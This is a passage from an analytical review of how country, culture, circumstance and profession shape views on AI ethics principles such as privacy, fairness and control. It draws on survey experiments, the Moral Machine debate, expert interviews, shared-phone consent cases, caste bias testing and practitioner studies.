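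The situation participants imagined mattered about as much as their country. Justice and fairness gained 0.114 when participants imagined applying for a loan, which made it their top principle, and lost 0.073 when they imagined being taught by AI. This gap is wider than the one between China and the United States. Non-maleficence gained 0.150 in the medical situation and lost 0.093 in the financial one. Guidelines for banks and hospitals in the same country may need to differ as much as guidelines for banks in two different countries.

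### Differences within countries

The four segments show how much people differ within a country. In the country columns of the table below, each figure is the segment's average size plus the country's estimated effect, with participants' other characteristics held constant. Some of these columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Segment | All participants | Strongest preference | United States | Germany | China | Australia |
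|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy (1.57) | 16% | 15% | 8% | 21% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Justice and fairness (0.59) | 29% | 30% | 26% | 27% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility (0.10) | 50% | 40% | 64% | 35% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Non-maleficence (2.08) | 5% | 14% | 3% | 17% |

The model includes every segment in every country, and the balanced moderates are about equally common in all four. The probability of choosing privacy over solidarity ranges from 50% to 83% across segments, but only from 52% to 59% across countries. If we assume everyone in a segment gives privacy the same weight, and use the segment shares in the table, differences between countries account for only about 4% of the variation in that weight.

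This comparison somewhat favours the segments, because the model derives them from the same choices it is used to explain, whereas people's countries are fixed in advance. Still, the segment model fitted the choices better than a model using country and situation together (7.3% versus 4.6% better than a coin toss). A mixed logit, which lets weights vary from person to person, fitted worse than the basic model. This probably reflects a problem with the set-up or estimation, because a mixed logit normally includes the basic model as a special case.

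The largest segment is the hardest to interpret. Carroll and colleagues call its members ethically disengaged and suggest that they trust institutions to oversee AI, because responsibility was the only principle with a statistically significant weight. But that weight was a tiny 0.10, which means members would choose responsibility over solidarity 52.5% of the time. The experiment also measured only preferences between principles, as other forced choices do, so the segment could include both people who consider all eleven principles essential and people who consider them all worthless.

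Some members of this segment may not have been paying attention. The researchers excluded only ten people, for failing an attention check at the start or not consenting, and a participant who passed the check but then clicked at random would look disengaged. If many participants did this, the true variation within countries is smaller than it appears. The true difference between China and the other countries is also smaller, since Chinese participants were the most likely to belong to this segment.

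### Safety and innovation in seven countries

A newer and much larger study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), also found weaker preferences in China. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 respondents per country and quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

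Overall, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. This preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. Chinese respondents also chose safety-first proposals more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), so it is unclear whether they had a preference.

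Careless answers are a less convincing explanation here, because the Chinese respondents had clear preferences about the other two features. They favoured government over company control and national over international rules. They were also among the strongest supporters of regulating AI. So they seem to care how AI is governed, even if they are more willing than Germans to put innovation first.

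The difference may come from beliefs as well as values. An Indian respondent might care as much about safety as a German one but expect AI to cause less harm. Across the study, people who considered AI riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Chinese and Indian respondents may give more weight to economic growth, but they did not test this.

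### Whether to control AI or connect with it

Both of these studies asked people to choose from a list the researchers had drawn up. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked what kind of relationship people want with AI, which most guidelines leave out. They started from a theory in cultural psychology that European Americans tend to see themselves as independent individuals who act on their surroundings, while Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings and influenced by them. In this theory, African Americans tend to combine both views. The researchers predicted that people would want to relate to AI the way they see themselves relating to their surroundings.

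Their main study analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each read about one imaginary AI system, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered species. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the AI does, and to have a sense of connection with it. They also made nine choices about their ideal AI, such as whether it should have feelings. The researchers combined these choices into a score from 1 to 2 for how much the AI should be able to influence people.

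| Measure | European American | African American | Chinese | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 0.05 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 0.17 |
| AI's capacity to influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 0.33 |

The effect size, η² (eta squared), is the share of the variation in answers associated with group membership. For control it is only 5%, and the Chinese average is still close to 4. If ratings are roughly normal, a randomly chosen Chinese respondent would rate control lower than a randomly chosen European American about 65% of the time. This difference is small, similar to the one between American practitioners and the public.

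The gap over connection is much larger. By the same calculation, the Chinese respondent would rate connection higher about 79% of the time. In one of the individual choices, 82% of the Chinese respondents wanted their ideal AI to have feelings and emotions, compared with 44% of African Americans and 24% of European Americans.

Guidelines often call for human control over AI, but connection with AI is not among the eleven principles on the 2019 list. A survey based on that list would have found the small difference between countries on control and missed the large one on connection.

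About 70% of the Chinese respondents were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans, and the Chinese group was almost nine years younger on average. The differences in the two groups' answers remained when Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. But the measures were new, and the researchers don't know whether the answers predict how people treat actual AI systems. For example, someone may like the idea of an AI with feelings but find a home management system with feelings tiresome to use.

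### The Moral Machine

The most famous comparison of countries is older and concerns only whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website that collected almost 40 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. Overall, people preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

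Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters, Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which included most of Latin America. The researchers put all nine preferences on a common scale before clustering, so the clusters reflect patterns of relative difference, not the size of the differences. The participants had chosen to visit the study's website, and the researchers acknowledge that these participants may not represent their countries.

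The main criticism is that visitors had to choose between two groups of victims and couldn't ask for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with about 2,350 people in the United States and the UK. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When other participants could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so.

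In *Reply to*, published alongside the criticism, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the two unequal options contained the word "kill" and the equal one did not. When Bigman and Gray used a less flattering description of equal treatment, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to show how much each factor should count. Most of the strong preferences also appeared in these data, including the one for saving the young, but the preference for saving people of high status disappeared. However, the sliders started at positions based on each visitor's earlier decisions, which may have made the two sets of answers look more consistent than they were.

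Neither side tested whether offering an equal option would shrink the gaps between countries. This is the most important question for comparing countries, because some of the variation in the original experiment may come from differences in how people respond when they dislike both answers.

### Practitioners in different countries

The people in these studies were mostly potential users of AI, but a guideline also has to reach the people who build it, and there is less evidence about them. Deng and colleagues found several signs of national differences in their review of research on industry, but most come from studies that each interviewed people in only one country. One study traced German practitioners' interest in ethics partly to the country's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how their workplace is run. Another found that Norwegian practitioners emphasised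 equity and wanted users to have a voice in design, in keeping with Norway's tradition of participatory design.

These findings may reflect institutions as much as personal values. A German engineer who expects a works council to object to a monitoring system has a reason to think about privacy, whatever the engineer's own priorities.

A 2023 study in the review compared practitioners in the US and China directly. US practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more optimistic and thought big data and AI could reduce income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat this as a sign of low awareness of responsible AI in China. But reducing regional inequality is also a matter of fairness, and the Chinese practitioners may have been thinking of a different kind of inequality. They may also have had different expectations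 about whether the technology would help. A guideline that mentions only racial and gender discrimination might seem irrelevant to them.

Surveys that cover more countries tend to have too few people in each. Eryilmaz (2026), in *A cross-cultural examination of ethical issues in AI development*, surveyed 127 people in 11 European countries, including Türkiye. More than a third worked in technology. Answers differed most between countries on whether AI damages people's emotional experience (η² = 0.125, which Eryilmaz describes as moderate). But with 11 groups and 127 people, chance would produce an average η² of about 0.08. Most of the questions were also about beliefs, such as whether AI is free from bias, rather than values.

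### Why nationality is a poor stand-in for culture

Researchers often sort people by country because country is easier to record than culture. Ge and colleagues define culture broadly, as shared ideas, practices and products that change over time, and include differences of geography, gender, race, age, profession and social class. They note that some parts of China are more independent in outlook than others.

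Comparisons between countries can hide differences within them. In the same study, the gap between African Americans and European Americans over connection with AI was 0.53 points on the five-point scale, almost half of the gap between European Americans and Chinese respondents (1.20). Grouping all the Americans together would have hidden it. Cultural similarities can also cross borders. In the Moral Machine data, Spain was closer to its European neighbours than to Spanish-speaking Latin America, but France was in the Southern cluster.

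National averages can also hide differences between social classes. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people did. If an online panel reaches mostly professionals in one country and a wider mix of people in another, the measured difference between the countries will partly reflect class.

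### How law and survey methods can create differences

Laws can change how people answer questions about their priorities without changing their values. In studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, practitioners in several European countries said they knew about privacy and security because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. An engineer who mentions privacy first may be recalling a compliance course. Strong legal protection could also lead users to give privacy less weight, because they may see little point in choosing a feature that the law already guarantees. This might be why the German participants in the choice experiment gave privacy less weight than the Australians did, but the researchers did not ask them for their reasons.

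Translation can change what participants are asked. Carroll and colleagues used back-translation, in which a second translator turns the text back into English so that researchers can compare it with the original. This catches many mistakes, but some differences remained. The German heading for non-maleficence means "no harm", while the Chinese one, 无恶意, means "no malice". A badly designed medical system can do harm without malice. The bullet points underneath mentioned safety and unintentional harm, so careful readers would have understood. But participants who relied on the heading were judging a different principle, and this was the principle on which China's weight was furthest below average. The English version of beneficence also referred to "socio-economic opportunity", while the Chinese version referred to socio-economic development, which is less clearly a benefit to the individual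 user.

The Americans were also almost ten years older on average than the Chinese participants. The Chinese participants came from the survey platform Credamo and the others from Prolific, so any difference in how carefully the two platforms' members answer would look like a difference between China and the West. The quality of answers can differ a great deal between samples. In the study by Ge and colleagues, attention checks removed 34% of the Chinese respondents and only 11% of the European Americans, though the results were the same with everyone included.

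Finally, people in different countries may use rating scales differently, as may practitioners and the public, and some groups agree more readily with any statement they are given. Choice experiments largely avoid this problem, although careless clicking can still distort their results. With ratings, it helps to include some questions on which a group should score higher than the other and some on which it should score lower. In Ge and colleagues' study, the Chinese respondents rated control lower than the European Americans did and connection higher, and a general habit of giving high or low ratings can't explain both differences.

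## What privacy, transparency and fairness mean to experts in ten countries

Jakesch et al. and Carroll et al. explained each value to their participants, so their studies can't show how people in different countries would define the values on their own.

For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from ten countries: three from Bangladesh, two each from New Zealand and Nigeria, and one each from France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, the United States and Zambia. Most worked in universities or research. All had experience of developing, deploying or governing AI and knew a particular culture well. In video interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers listed bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy, and asked the experts to "define each value based on your cultural context".

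Oguine and colleagues conclude that the experts accepted the values in international guidelines but understood them differently than intended. They call these differences "translation gaps". The interviews help show how an instruction could go wrong, but they are weak evidence that culture causes the differences.

### What the experts said

The experts described privacy as something that families and communities share. One said that in Māori extended families "we talk about us, rather than I", and another quotation is a complaint that privacy laws recognize only the individual. They reasoned that one person's disclosures can affect their relatives' reputation and wellbeing, so the relatives should have a say. They also said that when people decide whether to share data, they rely more on how well they know and trust whoever is asking than on formal consent.

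This idea of collective privacy combines two things. A community may want to decide together what outsiders do with information about it, and members of a family may expect to read each other's messages. A person can want their community to have that control and still hate having relatives read their messages.

On transparency, the experts wanted people to be able to question a system and trace its decisions, because otherwise they would have no reason to trust it. One described farmers who ask how an AI system knows whether it will rain. Nobody can tell them, so they become uncomfortable about sharing their data. A company could publish its source code, as some guidelines recommend, without helping these farmers. But a farmer in Kansas would probably ask the same question and have just as little use for the code, so the difference may be between experts and everyone else rather than between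 cultures.

The experts understood fairness as equity in access and representation. One said "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it", and the Ghanaian expert complained that technology companies prefer communities that already have smartphones, electricity and fast internet. Oguine and colleagues contrast this with checking whether a system produces similar outcomes for different groups. A bank that takes loan applications only through an app could pass that check by approving men and women at the same rate, but people without smartphones would never appear in its data. The experts' definition would lead the bank to offer another way to apply instead of just examining its model.

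### Asking for consent on a shared phone

Guidelines often tell companies to ask users for consent before collecting their personal data. Suppose a lender in South Asia does this for an app that estimates creditworthiness from the messages, calls and contacts on a phone. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) reported that popular lending apps in India treated it as a good sign if users called their parents daily, had more than 58 contacts or played car-racing games. Suppose also that the applicant is a woman who shares her phone with her husband and his brother.

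An analyst who thinks of privacy as individual control will add a consent screen. When the woman taps "I agree", the app also reads the messages of her husband, who hasn't agreed. If his brother plays car-racing games, her credit score goes up. The lender has followed the instruction, but the instruction was meant to let people decide what happens to their own data, and the husband and his brother had no say.

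This problem also affects fairness methods. Sambasivan and colleagues, who interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers working with marginalised communities in India, point out that these methods usually assume each record belongs to one person. Their interviewees said this assumption often fails in India, where women borrow phones and people use several SIM cards. In door-to-door surveys, the head of the household, typically a man, often answered for the women, and the data collectors recorded his answers as the women's.

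An analyst who sees privacy as collective might instead ask the household to agree. This takes account of the husband and his brother and fits some families' expectations. Alzahrani and Sharma (2026), in *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, interviewed 31 children, parents and teachers in Saudi Arabia, and the children said they should not give chatbots family photos or relatives' names. But if the household's consent in practice means the husband's, the wife who applied loses control of her own data, because he learns that she wants a loan and can refuse on her behalf.

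People who share phones often want privacy from each other. For *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff*, Ahmed, Haque and colleagues (2019) studied 21 young adults in Dhaka, Bangladesh, who shared their phones with friends, partners or relatives. All 21 worried that sharing would expose something private, and 16 said that relatives or partners took their phones to inspect them. The researchers gave participants a photo app with two passwords, one for a gallery they could show to others and one for a secret gallery. Over three weeks, participants logged in to the secret gallery a median of 9.5 times and the shared one 5.5 times. One woman's boyfriend liked the app until he realized she could use it to hide things from him.

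Chakraborty and Garg (2025) found a similar tension among married women in rural India, who shared passwords with family but avoided being visible online. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a menstrual-health chatbot for women in Pakistan, one participant with a shared phone used an app lock to keep some things private.

This suggests that the analyst could also respond to the guideline by giving each person who uses the phone a separate, hidden login. That would help the woman keep her application secret from her husband, which neither kind of consent does. But the lender could still read everyone's messages. A team that thinks of privacy mainly as protection from relatives might build the login and forget about protection from the lender.

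The same conflicts arise with AI chatbots. Alzahrani and Sharma found Saudi families sharing ChatGPT accounts. One mother learned from her child's chats that other children were bullying the child, which is a good reason for parents to have access. Another child was uneasy about parents seeing the chats and thought ChatGPT should not save them. Some people bought access to accounts shared with strangers to save money, and one buyer found a girl's photos and medical information in the chat history. People could have accepted the company's terms without agreeing to let others on the account see their chats.

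Sambasivan and colleagues suggest exploring collective consent and data trusts, in which a community has more control over its data. They also note that Indians often agree to give data because they trust the person collecting it, and this trust may not extend to an AI system that uses the data later. But a simpler solution for the lending app is not to read the messages. The lender would lose some information about who will repay, but it would no longer have to decide whose consent counts.

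### A fairness test with American categories

Software fairness tests usually give a system inputs that represent different groups and compare the results. Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues argue in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (2026) that these tests present Western ideas of fairness as universal. They object that testers use Western demographic categories and datasets, and often treat the majority group's results as the standard from which other groups deviate.

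Suppose an Indian lender uses a test from the United States that compares approval rates by gender and race. The lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants, including half of the men and half of the women. Nearly all the applicants belong to the US category "Asian", so the racial comparison finds nothing. About 170 of the applicants would be Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, if their share matched that in India's population. The test would miss the gap if the lender approved 51 of these 170, a rate of 30%, compared with 54% for everyone else (449 of 830).

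The clues to a person's group also differ between countries. In the United States, a postcode can reveal a lot about race because of past segregation. Sambasivan and colleagues note that slums and expensive houses often share a postcode in India, while surnames can reveal caste and religion. An analyst in India who follows American advice and removes postcodes may therefore leave surnames, the stronger clue, in the data.

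AI models can pick up these clues without being asked to. Christopher's *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* describes how the sociologist Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to polish the English in a fellowship application that didn't mention a surname. ChatGPT added "Sharma", a name associated with privileged castes, apparently after misreading an email address. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", and overwhelmingly named Brahmins, traditionally the highest caste, when asked who is clever. Newer models may do better, but a test that covered only American racial groups wouldn't show whether they do.

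The obvious remedy is to test language models for caste bias. Researchers have built tools for this, such as *DECASTE*, which looks for open and implicit caste stereotypes. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* presents a benchmark of how well models understand Indian languages and culture, but general tests like this are not a substitute, because a model can know a great deal about caste and still repeat the stereotypes.

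A lender that wants to test for caste has to record applicants' caste or guess it from their names, which creates a new privacy risk. It also has to decide what a fair result would be. Nearly everyone Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed brought up reservations, the quotas for Dalits and other disadvantaged groups that India's constitution provides for. If the lender reserved some loans for Dalits and accepted lower credit scores from them, that policy would count as discrimination under a test that required the same cut-off for everyone. Someone who considers reservations fair would see it as a correction for past discrimination.

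Missing categories and conflicting ideas of fairness need different solutions, though Barcomb and colleagues treat them as parts of one cultural problem. An American engineer who wants equal approval rates for racial groups would probably want them for castes too, once somebody explained what caste is. A better list of categories would help with this failure to recognize a group. The disagreement about reservations would remain even with a perfect list, because it is about what fairness means. Barcomb and colleagues offer no new data, so they can't show which problem is more common.

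Hiring Indian engineers wouldn't necessarily solve the recognition problem either. Several interviewees in the 2021 study said that India's AI engineers were largely men from privileged castes and classes, and one said that these engineers had never encountered discrimination. Sambasivan and colleagues also warn that adapting fairness tests to India could be "window dressing" if people can't challenge a decision or don't appear in the data. About half of India's population had no internet access at the time.

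### How much of the difference is cultural

The interviews by Oguine and colleagues can't show how common any of these views are. Of the 62 suitable people the researchers identified through their own search, 17 agreed to take part and 14 completed an interview. People who are unhappy with international guidelines may have been more likely to accept. Seven of the countries had only one participant, so the interviews can't distinguish the views of Jamaicans, for example, from those of one Jamaican academic. Oguine and colleagues acknowledge that the experts don't represent their cultures.

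The question also prompted people to look for differences. Someone asked to define privacy "based on your cultural context" is unlikely to reply that it means the same thing everywhere. A neutral question might have produced more ordinary answers, such as keeping bank details safe.

The published evidence for collective privacy is especially thin. Both main quotations are attributed to the same participant, an academic from Bangladesh, although one is about Māori families. This could be a labelling mistake, or the academic could have been describing another culture. Oguine and colleagues don't report how many experts held each view. They also don't quote the French or American expert on what any of the values means, so the supposedly Western definitions come from guidelines and earlier literature.

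Many of the experts' complaints were about infrastructure and power. People without reliable electricity may define fairness as access because they lack access, and they might define it differently if they had it. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) shows that researchers can at least count infrastructure problems separately from cultural ones. Of 385 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, 51.9% reported cultural or linguistic problems with AI tools and 43.1% reported slow responses or weak internet connections. Connection problems were more common in Kenya (47.0%) than in Nigeria (33.9%), while cultural and linguistic problems were about equally common in both.

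Even the cultural category includes technical problems. The most common complaint in it was that AI misunderstood the user's accent or language (29.0%), which better software could fix without anyone changing their idea of fairness. The respondents were also mostly young, educated people recruited through social media and professional networks, and the survey didn't ask what they meant by any of the values.

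All the participants in the Dhaka study owned a smartphone, and Ahmed and colleagues concluded that they shared their phones because of custom rather than poverty. Yet they still wanted individual privacy. One participant, whose friends looked through her phone, said she couldn't really forbid them to use it. If she had told a researcher that phones are for sharing, this might have shown only that she felt unable to refuse.

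People in the same country can also understand privacy differently. *Ask this from the person who has private stuff*, a study of 40 people in Pakistan, found significant differences between men and women. Researchers who interview one expert per country could easily mistake a difference of gender or class for a national one.

### How to separate culture from circumstances

A better study would describe the lending app to people in several countries and ask what, if anything, was wrong with it, without first mentioning culture or privacy. In each country, it would include people who share phones and people who don't, and people with good and bad internet connections. If Americans who share phones answered like Bangladeshis who do, living arrangements would explain the answers better than nationality.

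The researchers could also randomly assign participants to read one of two versions of the story. In the first, the family shares a phone because it can't afford another. In the second, everyone has a phone but the family shares them anyway. If participants wanted the household to give consent only in the first version, the preference would depend on circumstances. If they wanted it in both, that would be better evidence of a difference in what privacy means to them.

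Participants would need to answer in private. Alzahrani and Sharma held their first interview with a parent and child together, noticed that the child's answers mirrored the parent's, and interviewed later parents and children separately. The people who classify the answers should not know which country each one came from, since they might otherwise see collectivism in answers from countries where they expect it.

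The study would also need many more people. If 40% of one group and 60% of another preferred household consent, researchers would need about 97 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more people to tell whether the effect of sharing a phone differs between countries.

To connect their findings to guidelines, the researchers would have to include the people who write guidelines and the practitioners who use them. They could give teams in different countries the same instruction about consent, ask each team to design the app, and have the people who wrote the instruction judge the designs without knowing who made them. The teams should have the same budget and deadline, because a team without time to build separate logins will produce a single consent screen whatever it thinks privacy means.

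## How professions with a common purpose reach different ethical decisions

People in the same country who want the same outcome can still disagree about privacy because of their work. A detective and a support worker may both want to end human trafficking, but the detective looks for traces that victims leave online, while the support worker helps victims avoid leaving any. If a guideline requires both of them to respect privacy, they will read it with different ideas of what could go wrong.

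*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) examines AI systems for anti-trafficking work. The researchers chose this field because its members share a strong commitment to a cause. Commercial pressure is an obvious explanation when a technology company ignores its own principles, but it is less obvious why people who all want to stop exploitation would make different ethical decisions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers interviewed 14 people who design, build or govern these systems, and identified them only by letters.

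### What people notice in different settings

People in investigations saw failing to find a victim as the greatest danger. Participant A, who had a law enforcement background, searched for patterns across visa categories, travel histories, addresses and financial records. In this view, linking more data produces more leads.

People who supported survivors worried more about exposing them. Participant N, whose organisation runs a chatbot that gives information to possible victims, pointed out that an abuser might be monitoring the user.

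In compliance work, companies check their suppliers for forced labour, and they pay attention to harm to workers mainly when it threatens the company. Participant H worked on a platform that rates supply chains as low, medium or high risk. Participant I, an adviser to charities and other organisations, doubted that lowering a company's risk necessarily helps workers. A company that discovers forced labour at a factory can lower its own risk by buying from another factory, without helping the workers at the first.

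Researchers often questioned what the data meant. Participant G, who worked for an international organisation, warned that recorded cases show only how many people received help. If a support service closes, the number of recorded victims may fall while exploitation continues as before.

The setting did not determine what every participant noticed. Participant K, an academic who builds tools for police and border agencies, worried about surveillance and biased training data, which A treated as "noise". When the interviewer asked A whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, A replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry." Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that an investigator's outlook makes this concern hard to put into words. If so, A and K differed in whether they recognized the problem, but A may also have wanted to avoid a sensitive subject.

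It is often hard to tell why interviewees don't mention a topic. *Responsible AI in the Software Industry* (de Morais Leça, Bento and de Souza Santos, 2024) reports that 25 practitioners at a South American software company never directly mentioned privacy or security. But the interviewers had asked about bias and discrimination, so the participants may just have been answering the questions.

### How a concern about privacy changes two systems

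Do-Ngoc and Carmel follow ethical concerns through four steps: perception, judgement, action and what ends up in the finished system. Their best example is the concern that data could identify or trace someone.

N saw traceable data as a threat to the user's safety. Participant E, who develops tools for online investigations, saw the same kind of data as a way to find victims. E recognized a duty to protect privacy, but understood it as keeping data secure after collecting it.

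E judged that the seriousness of child trafficking outweighed privacy. E said that where people are being exploited, "they have no right to privacy". It is unclear whether "they" means the traffickers or the victims. If E meant the traffickers, N might well agree. E and N could still disagree about the privacy of everyone else in E's data, which included internet traffic and advertising records.

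K weighed the same conflict differently. K saw the benefits of linking personal data but thought identifying individuals was far riskier, and that human rights justified limiting what investigators could do. Both K and E build tools for investigations, so the tools' purpose can't fully explain their judgements.

People need authority to act on a judgement. G's unit had a mandate to protect victims, so G could refuse to share victims' records with law enforcement. The unit produced synthetic data for research, which are artificial records that preserve statistical patterns without describing real people. G admitted that somebody might eventually find a way to reverse the process. E relied on several layers of validation and left the final decision to the courts, but a court is unlikely to protect people whose data E collected but who were never prosecuted.

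These decisions led to very different systems. N's chatbot has no user accounts, does not collect IP addresses (which can help trace an internet connection), and resets after two hours of inactivity. It also has a quick-exit button, and contracts limit what outside suppliers can keep. E chose to "label it, audit it, validate it", with spot checks for bias and audits of where the data came from. This should make the results more reliable, but it doesn't address whether E should have collected the data. Both N and E could truthfully report on a checklist that they had safeguards for personal data.

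N's approach also has a drawback, because the chatbot has no record of returning users who need continued help. People who work closely with victims don't always want to collect less data. When Participant B's team was developing a screening tool for workers, frontline staff supported adding photographs to distinguish workers with similar names, but the developers decided the photographs were too dangerous for the workers.

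The study relies on what participants said about their own work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not interview any survivors or observe anyone building a system. N and E were also building different products, so it is unclear whether N would make E's choices in E's job.

### Three ways of reasoning about an AI agent

Giving everyone the same problem makes it easier to compare how they think. In 30-minute interviews for *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) presented three dilemmas to 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision). The dilemmas had ten parts, and new facts complicated the situation as the interview went on.

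The researchers expected participants to weigh the twelve values from Jakesch and colleagues' survey, but most very rarely did. Many talked about the law, company policy or business practice instead, and the researchers sorted their reasoning into three frameworks.

In the customer-centred framework, the provider supplies a lawful and trustworthy tool, and the customer decides how to use it. One software engineer asked whether OneNote, a note-taking program, would be at fault if someone used it to plan a robbery. Design-centred reasoning focuses on safeguards, such as having a person make the final decision. Ethics-centred reasoning is based on moral duties beyond the law and company policy. One product manager said that something can be wrong without being illegal.

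One of the dilemmas concerns an agent that assigns jobs to field workers based on their past performance, location and availability. Some workers get more jobs than others, and this may reinforce itself over time. Changing the algorithm would help but make the scheduling less efficient. The provider then learns that customers use the agent's recommendations to help decide bonuses, promotions and dismissals. Next, the agent turns out to favour people who start at certain times and accept irregular hours, which in practice means men, younger workers and people without children. Finally, the affected workers go to the press.

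A customer-centred practitioner might tell customers about the pattern and warn them that they could be breaking employment law. The practitioner might also offer a setting that spreads jobs more evenly, but let each customer decide whether to use it.

A design-centred colleague would be more likely to change the agent. They could limit the self-reinforcing effect, test regularly for gaps between groups, and require a manager to review the recommendations before they affect anyone's pay.

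An ethics-centred colleague might object that parents lose income because they can't work irregular hours, even if this is legal and customers are satisfied. This colleague might insist on more equal scheduling for every customer and accept the loss of efficiency.

All three could sincerely endorse a guideline that AI agents should be fair, but they would still disagree about who should make the scheduling fair and how much efficiency to give up for it.

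The instructions may have made the customer-centred answer more attractive. The interviewer told participants to assume that everyone had given informed consent and that the people setting up the agent fully understood how it would work. It is reasonable to hold customers responsible under those conditions, but a real customer might not know that the agent favours men.

The finding that participants rarely used the listed values also depends on how the researchers classified their answers. Customer-centred reasoning included respect for customers' autonomy, and design-centred reasoning included transparency. Autonomy and transparency are both among the twelve values, so participants may have relied on values without naming them. However, the interviewer had told participants that the scenarios were about ethics and touched on twelve values. If they still talked mainly about law and business,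 that probably reflects how they usually think about such problems.

Roberts and Zarrin do not report that a second, independent coder checked their labels, which are not entirely consistent. They quote an engineering manager as an example of design-centred reasoning, but later describe the same person as consistently customer-focused. They also suggest that technical staff leaned towards design-centred reasoning while product and project staff split between the other two types, but with 11 participants the evidence for this is weak.

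### How disciplines and roles define fairness

Different professions may also mean different things by "fairness". *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) was an early comparison of how several disciplines use the word. Lawyers are concerned with discrimination and with people's right to see and challenge the evidence against them. Social scientists look at how institutions and power affect people's opportunities, while computer scientists often define fairness as a statistical property, such as equal error rates.

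The main example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether people who have been arrested will be arrested again. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people in a Florida county who were not rearrested, the software had labelled Black people high risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same risk of rearrest for both groups.

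Both can be right, as a simplified example shows. Suppose police later rearrest 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 250 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, the software labels 60% of the people who are rearrested as high-risk, and 60% of the people it labels high-risk are rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk and rearrested | 300 | 150 |
| Labelled high risk but not rearrested | 200 | 100 |
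| Everyone not rearrested | 500 | 750 |
| Share of those not rearrested who got the label | 40% | 13% |

People who get the label are rearrested at the same rate in both groups, but among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are three times as likely to get it as those in group B. When the groups' overall rearrest rates differ, software that makes mistakes can't give both groups the same rearrest rate among labeled people, the same share of rearrests caught and the same rate of false alarms.

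Both sides in this dispute used statistics, so it was not really between two disciplines. Mulligan and colleagues point out that each definition served somebody's interests. Courts want scores they can interpret consistently, while people who have been arrested want to avoid a false high-risk label. Professionals may also work around a definition they disagree with. Mulligan and colleagues cite research by Angèle Christin, who found probation officers changing the information they entered until a risk-assessment tool produced the score they considered right.

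Engineers and lawyers may disagree about how a bank should correct unequal approval rates. An engineer could equalize the rates by setting a lower cut-off for one racial group. A US lawyer might object that this is disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. But keeping one cut-off could lead to a claim of disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient business justification. According to *It's complicated* (2025), fairness is not a specific legal term in the EU, where the closest equivalent is arguably non-discrimination. Engineers and lawyers may therefore interpret a guideline requiring a "fair" system differently.

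*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026), a more recent comparison, found a similar divide between 45 software engineering articles and 25 from the human sciences. All 45 engineering articles defined fairness by how a system distributes outcomes, while the human science articles emphasized inequality and power. However, the researchers specifically looked for human science articles that criticized engineers' approaches, which could have made the divide look wider. Also, 19 of the engineering articles additionally defined fairness as an impartial and respectful process, which is close to the legal idea.

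People in the same occupation can disagree as well. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 AI practitioners whose projects covered 23 countries. Twelve defined fairness by the quality and balance of data, ten by the model's behaviour, and four as an ethical or operational responsibility. At a bank, someone using the first definition would check whether the training data include enough women. Someone using the second would check whether the model treats women differently, which it might do even with balanced data.

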